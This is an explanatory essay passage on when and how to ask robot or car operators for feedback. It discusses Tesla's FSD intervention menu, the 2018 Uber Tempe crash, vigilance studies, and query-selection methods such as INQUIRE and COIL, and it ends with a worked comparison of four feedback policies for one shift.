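The nearest evidence comes from another Tesla feature, a counter that records how far a driver has gone without taking over. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* warned that such a counter would encourage people to use FSD where they shouldn't. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that one driver reached 25,000 miles and posted a video in which the car drove over a huge pothole and past a do-not-enter sign. Critics argue that drivers let such things happen to protect their streaks.

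Some drivers also found ways to interrupt FSD without ending the streak. They unbuckled their seatbelts while moving or pressed the park button, which applies the emergency brake. Owners report pressing it even at highway speed. This suggests that discouraging takeovers can change how people intervene as well as how often. But people who chase records are unusual, and losing a streak of thousands of miles probably bothers them far more than tapping a menu would.

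It is hard to tell from Tesla's takeover counts whether the menu weakened supervision, because the company changed the driving software whenever it introduced or removed the menu. The streak counter also appeared in the same month as the menu. Tesla says v15 improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that the company has not defined a critical intervention or explained the basis of the comparison. If the count relied on drivers choosing "Critical", removing the menu would change it even if the car drove the same as before.

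A robotics team could run a cleaner test by freezing the policy and randomly assigning whole shifts to have questions or not. It would have to tell operators in advance whether a shift would include questions, because expecting a question might deter them from taking over. If operators normally take over 40 times a shift and questions reduce this to 36, the team would need about 37 shifts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that the counts vary only by chance. Someone should also review the recordings, since a fall in takeovers matters most if operators failed to take over when they needed to.

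### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. Besides monitoring safety, Uber's operators used a tablet in the car to tag events for later review, so the crash may seem like a warning about asking questions during deployment.

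The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour when its system detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergencies of this kind to the operator. But the operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up only about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

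The investigators found no link between the tagging duty and the last seconds before the crash. The tablet showed nothing to tag around that time, and the operator was not using it. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that she was distracted by her own phone throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

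The crash is therefore neither an example of an annotation task distracting an operator nor evidence that such tasks are safe. Uber had previously put two people in each car, and the NTSB found that removing the second raised the demands on the one who remained, but that finding concerns the whole job rather than tagging alone. One crash also isn't enough to tell how often tagging took operators' eyes off the road on other trips. Tablet tasks might also make phone use harder to spot, since a manager checking cabin video may not be able to tell a permitted glance at the tablet from a glance at a phone, but this is speculation.

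The crash does show how much can depend on one person's attention. Uber had deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking when its own system was driving, and made them available again after the crash. A team has a stronger case for asking operators questions while they work if the robot also brakes by itself to avoid hitting people.

### Can a small task keep an operator alert?

Attention can also lapse when supervisors have no other task. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Watching a robot that seldom fails is a similar task, and it becomes more similar as the policy improves and failures become rarer.

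A light task can help people stay alert. In *Potential Benefits and Costs of Concurrent Task Engagement to Maintain Vigilance* (2011), Atchley and Chan had 45 people drive a long, monotonous route in a simulator. Those given a verbal task near the end, when alertness was lowest, kept to their lane and steered better than those without one. *The Interaction between Highly Automated Driving and the Development of Drowsiness* (Schömig, Hargutt and colleagues, 2015) found that a quiz kept people from getting drowsy while an automated car drove them.

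Neither result shows that questions make people better at supervising robots. Atchley and Chan's participants were steering the car themselves, so they had to keep looking at the road. The quiz players were awake, but a person can be awake without watching for a particular fault. The studies do suggest that timing matters. A question might help an operator who has watched uneventful behavior for 40 minutes. Right after a takeover, the operator is already alert and busy, so a question adds a second task with little benefit.

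### Safer ways to ask

The obvious remedies differ in which kind of harm they prevent:

| Remedy | Eyes and attention | Next takeover | Discouraging takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only when the robot has stopped | Protected | Not delayed | Still possible |
| Let the operator answer by voice | Eyes free, mind still occupied | Possible delay | Still possible |
| Have a second person answer | Protected if the operator stays out of it | Not delayed | Mostly avoided |
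| Make the question optional | Depends on whether the operator answers | Depends on whether the operator answers | Mostly avoided |

Asking questions only after the robot has stopped gives the most protection for the least money. A robot arm can often hold still for a few seconds, though the pause takes up working time. A car has to be parked, because a driver at a red light still needs to watch the road. Park was the safest place to answer Tesla's menu, although Electrek saw the menu staying on the screen in Park as a sign of careless design. One tester quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) liked being able to deal with the smaller version later. But a driver who answers later may have forgotten the details or taken over several more times, so a deferred question needs a recording of the takeover beside it, as in reviews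 after a shift.

Voice input frees the eyes and hands, which is why Not a Tesla App expected voice notes to replace an earlier button for reporting problems, but it frees the mind less. *Talking to Your Car Can Drive You to Distraction* (2016), by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, tested 257 people with the voice-operated systems of ten car models. The mental workload was moderate to high, five days of practice did not remove it, and the effects could last up to 27 seconds after the interaction ended. Those systems handled tasks such as calls and music, often over several steps. Saying "two" to rate a takeover should be much easier, but explaining a takeover in a voice note is closer to those tasks.

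If two people supervise the robot, one can keep watching while the other answers the questions. Uber went back to two people per car when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. A second person is expensive, and the arrangement works only if the roles stay separate. The second person can judge how close the robot came to a collision, but may not know whether the operator took over out of fear, impatience or preference. Asking the operator to explain would bring back the distraction that the second person was there to prevent. It would be cheaper to have one colleague in an office answer questions about several robots from recordings.

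Optional questions let a busy operator keep working, and Electrek recommended a dismiss button and a time limit for Tesla's menu. But the answers come from an unrepresentative set of takeovers. If 2% of takeovers are critical, and drivers answer after half of the critical ones but only a tenth of the others, critical takeovers make up about 9% of the answers. A reviewer can estimate this serious distortion by checking a random sample of the unanswered takeovers. Random taps on a compulsory menu are harder to correct because they look like honest answers.

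For a robot that could injure someone, the safest default seems to be to ask questions only after the robot has stopped, provide a recording with each one, and let the operator skip it. Taking over still creates slightly more work for the operator if every takeover adds a question. A team could avoid this by asking the same number of questions at each stop, however often the operator took over, and making up the number with questions about stretches where the operator let the robot continue.

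## How should a system decide what to ask, and when?

Waiting until the robot has stopped protects the operator's attention, but the team still has to decide which questions are worth the operator's time. A question $Q$ is worth asking at a given moment if

$$V(Q) > E(Q) + p(Q)\,L .$$

$V(Q)$ is the expected benefit of the better behavior the answer leads to. $E(Q)$ is the operator's effort, $p(Q)$ is how much the question raises the chance of an accident, and $L$ is the loss from that accident. $V(Q)$, $E(Q)$ and $L$ need the same unit, such as minutes of the operator's time.

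Suppose a rating after a takeover takes 5 seconds to give and saves 18 seconds of later work. Asking for it is worthwhile only if the expected time lost to distraction is below 13 seconds. If the worst likely accident is a dropped jar that takes 10 minutes to clean up, the question is worth asking as long as it raises the chance of that accident by less than about 2 percentage points. But if a distracted operator could let the robot injure someone, and the team counts an injury as 20 million lost minutes (about $10 million at $30 an hour), the limit falls to about one in 90 million. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, a team would need about 280 million questions without an injury.

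Better questions don't solve this problem. No answer can be worth more than knowing the operator's cost function exactly, so $V$ has an upper limit. When people are near the robot, $p(Q)\,L$ can easily exceed that limit, and the last term then rules out every question while the robot is moving. Once the robot has stopped, $p$ falls to zero, unless expecting a question makes operators less willing to take over.

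### What an answer is worth

$V$ is hard to estimate, so researchers often use information instead. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the expected information that DemPref calculates for a question. They prove that a robot choosing questions this way should stop asking exactly when every remaining question scores below zero. The cost can reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. But it depends only on the question, so it is the same whether the robot is parked or moving. Someone also has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the person's work is worth.

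A question can also yield useless information. In the five-stretch example, comparing the stretches with costs 7 and 9 yields 0.47 bits, but the answer won't change the robot's behavior if it already avoids both.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, measure value by the later work an answer saves. Their system, COIL, plans for a whole sequence of tasks, such as packing objects from a conveyor into bins. For each task, the robot can use a skill it has, ask the person to teach it a new one, ask the person to do the task, or ask how the person wants it done. It asks about a preference only if

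$$c_{\text{pref}} + \bar J \le J ,$$

where $c_{\text{pref}}$ is the cost of asking, $J$ is the planned cost of all remaining tasks without the answer, and $\bar J$ is the average planned cost with it. Suppose there are two equally likely bins, a wrong choice costs 4, and a question costs 5. With one object left, guessing costs 2 on average, so the robot shouldn't ask. With ten similar objects left, guessing costs 20, so it should.

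COIL's total costs were 12% to 20% lower than the best alternative's in simulation and 23% lower on a real conveyor. After each failed lesson, the system lowers its estimate of how teachable the task is, and it eventually leaves that task to the person. When it asks for a preference, the person picks from all the options, which is simpler than comparing two stretches of behavior.

A cruder rule doesn't require estimating the value of each answer. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a cost per query and a total budget, and has the robot ask when its learning progress stalls or reverses. This rule would miss the grocery robot's rough grip if the team measured progress by bags packed. Merker and colleagues instead ask about features that earlier teaching left unclear, though in their user study they told the system which features these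 were.

### Choosing the kind of question

A system that can ask for several kinds of feedback also has to choose among them. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, present a method that compares demonstrations, corrections, preference queries and yes-or-no judgments on one scale. It translates every answer into a set of accepted paths and a set of rejected ones:

| Kind of feedback | Accepted | Rejected |
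|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The path the person showed | Every other path |
| Correction | The path after the person's changes | The robot's path |
| Preference query | The path the person chose | The other path |
| "Yes" | The robot's path | Every other path |
| "No" | Every other path | The robot's path |

The probability of an answer is the weight of the accepted paths divided by the total weight of both sets. Each path has weight $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the path's reward and $\beta$ is the person's reliability. This treatment of "yes" is questionable when the operator only tolerates a behavior, because approving the stretch with cost 3 doesn't mean ranking it above the stretch with cost 1.

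For each kind $i$, INQUIRE finds the question with the highest expected information gain $G_i$, in the same sense as DemPref. It then picks the kind

$$i^*=\arg\max_i \frac{G_i}{\log \lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the cost of an answer. Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference query and 5 for a yes-or-no judgment.

The formula is meant to favor the most information per unit of cost, but it divides by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration with a cost of 20 therefore needs only 1.86 times as much information to be chosen over a yes-or-no judgment with a cost of 5, although its cost is four times as high. The choice also depends on the unit of cost. If the same costs were expressed as 200 and 50, the demonstration would need only 1.35 times as much information. A cost of exactly 1 makes the formula divide by zero. A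 team that measures costs in minutes should therefore divide by the cost itself or subtract it from the information.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, with 20 questions each and a computer program as the teacher. When all kinds of feedback were assumed to take equal effort, the method asked for one demonstration and then mostly for preferences on three of the problems. On the fourth, where demonstrations were not available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to preferences. The robot needs coarse information early on and later needs to settle specific doubts. When the assumed effort differed between kinds of feedback, INQUIRE asked many more yes-or-no questions, which came at the start, in the middle or throughout, depending on the problem.

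On average, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref and learners limited to one kind of feedback. The advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration from the same situation adds almost nothing. But the teacher always knew the best answer, and the method used $\beta=20$ for every kind of feedback. As Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge, real operators don't always know the best answer, and their $\beta$ varies with the kind of feedback.

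INQUIRE doesn't account for the chance that people won't answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) include the probability that the person responds to each kind of request, along with its cost. Their formats include corrections with a severity label, which are much like rated takeovers. The label lets the robot learn that breaking a vase on carpet is less serious than breaking one on a hard floor, whereas without it the robot treats every corrected action as a severe mistake. They tested the method only in simulation and assumed that answers are immediate and accurate.

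*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) describes a system that chooses what kind of help to request while the robot works. The system samples many possible continuations from the policy. If these form two clear groups, asking the person to choose between two paths will resolve most of the uncertainty. If they vary mainly in one direction, the person can correct the motion along that direction, and if they scatter widely, the person should steer. The system selects the kind of help that leaves little uncertainty for little human input.

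Ten people used the system to help a robot arm without a camera pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it in the right bin. They spent less time and gave less input than when the robot always asked them to steer. Their workload did not rise significantly, and seven preferred the new system. The questions concern the robot's next movement, so they probably distract from supervision less than questions about the past. But the robot asks only when it is uncertain, so it would not ask before a confident mistake. The tested version also did not learn from the answers or let people take over on their own initiative.

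### Combining signals of unequal reliability

A robot that collects takeovers, ratings and comparisons needs a way to weigh them against each other. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every response as a noisy choice from a set of options. If $\mathcal C$ is the set, $\psi(c)$ the robot behavior that option $c$ stands for, and $r$ the reward function, the probability of choosing $c^*$ is

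$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}} .$$

With $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. For a preference query, the options are the two clips, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. When someone can switch the robot off, the options are to freeze it where it is or let it carry on, so staying silent is also a choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in these terms, including ratings.

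To combine $n$ responses, the robot multiplies their probabilities, each with its own reliability:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C_i}e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))}} .$$

Suppose the grocery robot considers it equally likely that the operator cares about speed or about gentleness. Three hasty takeovers suggest speed and one careful comparison suggests gentleness, and in each case the better option has an advantage of 3. Each response multiplies the odds of the preference it suggests by $e^{3\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the reliability of that type of response. If the robot assumes $\beta=1$ for both types, it concludes that the operator cares about speed, at odds of about 400 to 1. If takeovers actually have a reliability of 0.2 and the comparison has a reliability of 1, the evidence favors gentleness by 3.3 to 1.

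The product also assumes that the responses are independent once the reward is known, but a takeover and its rating may not be. An operator who wrongly thought the robot was about to hit a jar will take over and then rate the situation as critical, and the robot will count the same mistake twice.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that overestimating a person's reliability, $\beta$, does more harm than underestimating it. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes, but the probability of a mistaken response under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the assumed $\beta$ is too low, the robot learns slowly from good answers and may ask more questions than it needs.

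The best question also depends on how reliable the person is. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early on, and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when the person is unreliable, even if they are equally unreliable at both. A demonstrator can choose from many uninformative paths, which a comparison can leave out. Ghosal and colleagues' result counts against always collecting operator-controlled data first.

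To estimate $\beta$, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal and measured how well their responses served it. They tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. The estimates improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. They helped most when the robot chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. A robotics team could estimate $\beta$ for takeovers in the same way, by telling operators exactly which faults to correct in a practice session. But operators may behave differently when they follow their own standards, and a single number can't capture every bias. In simulation, for example, fitting $\beta$ did not help with people who were too optimistic about outcomes.

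### What the choice of channel reveals

Once operators can respond in several ways, the way they choose is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice. They model it in two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback $\mathcal C_i$, and then a particular response within it. The probability of the first choice is

$$P(\mathcal C_i\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta_0 R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0 R_j}},$$

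where $R_i$ is the reward the person can expect from using that kind of feedback, and $\beta_0$ is how well the person chooses among kinds.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world with lava, where a person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that took the unused option into account became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the path, and the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered enough to the person not to switch it off. Both inferences led to better behavior later. But when the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random and the robot assumed there was a reason for the choice, the robot learned a considerably worse reward. They conclude that dropping the assumption is safer for people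 who choose poorly.

Adding a feedback button can also make an operator's silence more informative. Suppose an operator takes over in 16% of stretches with cost 5 and never in stretches with cost 1. One stretch without a takeover then favors a cost of 1 over a cost of 5 by only 1.2 to 1. Now suppose the operator also has a button for "acceptable but could be better" and, when not taking over, presses it for 60% of stretches with cost 5 and 5% of stretches with cost 1. A stretch with neither a takeover nor a press then favors the lower cost by 2.8 to 1.

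This works only if the operator uses the button. If the operator presses it only a tenth as often, the ratio is 1.26 to 1. After ten silent repetitions, the real evidence for the lower cost is about 10 to 1, but a robot that assumes full use of the button calculates 33,000 to 1. The robot can't distinguish approval from the silence of an operator who is too busy to press the button. The button helps only if someone has measured how often the operator uses it for behavior of known quality, for example by having the operator grade a sample of silent stretches afterwards.

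Some evidence suggests that people use an optional feedback channel sensibly. In an experiment reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried the crates. They gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. Some saw a prompt after every third crate, and the others opened the question whenever they liked.

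People gave more answers when prompted, 9.2 each against 5.2 voluntarily, with no clear difference in workload. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones. The voluntary answers were also a much better match for people's later reports of how safe they had felt, though the size of that advantage is very uncertain. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four other people who never gave feedback, so the results don't show what complete silence means.

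### Four policies for a shift

The following example combines these considerations, using invented values. The grocery robot works an eight-hour shift with 40 takeovers, and it learns from them in every case. Its team considers asking nothing, asking for a rating after each takeover, asking for five comparisons at the end of the shift, or having someone review 60 randomly chosen tolerated stretches. A minute of the reviewer's time costs the same as a minute of the operator's.

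- **Ratings:** Each takes 5 seconds while the robot holds still, and saves 18 seconds of later work. The robot's lost working time doesn't count.
- **Comparisons:** Each takes 35 seconds. The robot can pack in two ways that the operator tolerates, and without answers it has an even chance of using the worse one. Their costs differ by 2, so each answer is right 88% of the time. The robot follows the majority. Using the better way is worth 30 minutes.
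- **Review:** Each stretch takes 20 seconds to watch and 5 to judge. There is a 50% chance that the robot has a fault that never causes a takeover. If it does, the fault appears in 2% of stretches, the reviewer always recognizes it, and fixing it is worth 120 minutes.

The majority of five answers is right 98.6% of the time, so the comparisons gain $(0.986-0.5)\times 30 = 14.6$ minutes. The reviewer has about a 70% chance of seeing the fault if it exists, so the review gains $0.5\times 0.70\times 120 \approx 42.1$ minutes, calculated with the unrounded probability.

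| Policy | Time spent | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Rating after each takeover | 3.3 min | 12.0 min | 8.7 min |
| Five comparisons | 2.9 min | 14.6 min | 11.7 min |
| Review of 60 stretches | 25.0 min | 42.1 min | 17.1 min |

The review has the largest net gain, although it takes by far the most time. The next table shows the net gains in minutes when one assumption changes at a time.

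| Changed assumption | Ratings | Comparisons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden fault appears in 0.5% of stretches | 8.7 | 11.7 | −9.4 |
| The chance of a hidden fault is 20% | 8.7 | 11.7 | −8.1 |
| The two ways of packing differ by only 0.5, and the better one is worth 7.5 minutes | 8.7 | −1.3 | 17.1 |
| The robot keeps moving, and each rating adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage worth 5,000 minutes | −11.3 | 11.7 | 17.1 |

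The ranking depends most on how likely the team thinks a hidden fault is. If that probability is below about 43%, the comparisons beat the review, and below about 30%, the review is worse than asking nothing. The team can't estimate this probability from the takeover record, because the fault never causes a takeover. Ratings rank first only if hidden faults are unlikely, the acceptable ways of packing are nearly equal, and the robot can safely wait.

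The team could also combine the policies, and using all three gains 37.5 minutes if their benefits don't overlap. But the best choice changes from one shift to the next. If the first review finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls from 50% to 23%, and a second review of the same size would lose 5.7 minutes. Another review becomes worthwhile when the team retrains the robot or gives it a new task, since either could introduce a fault that the first review could not have found.
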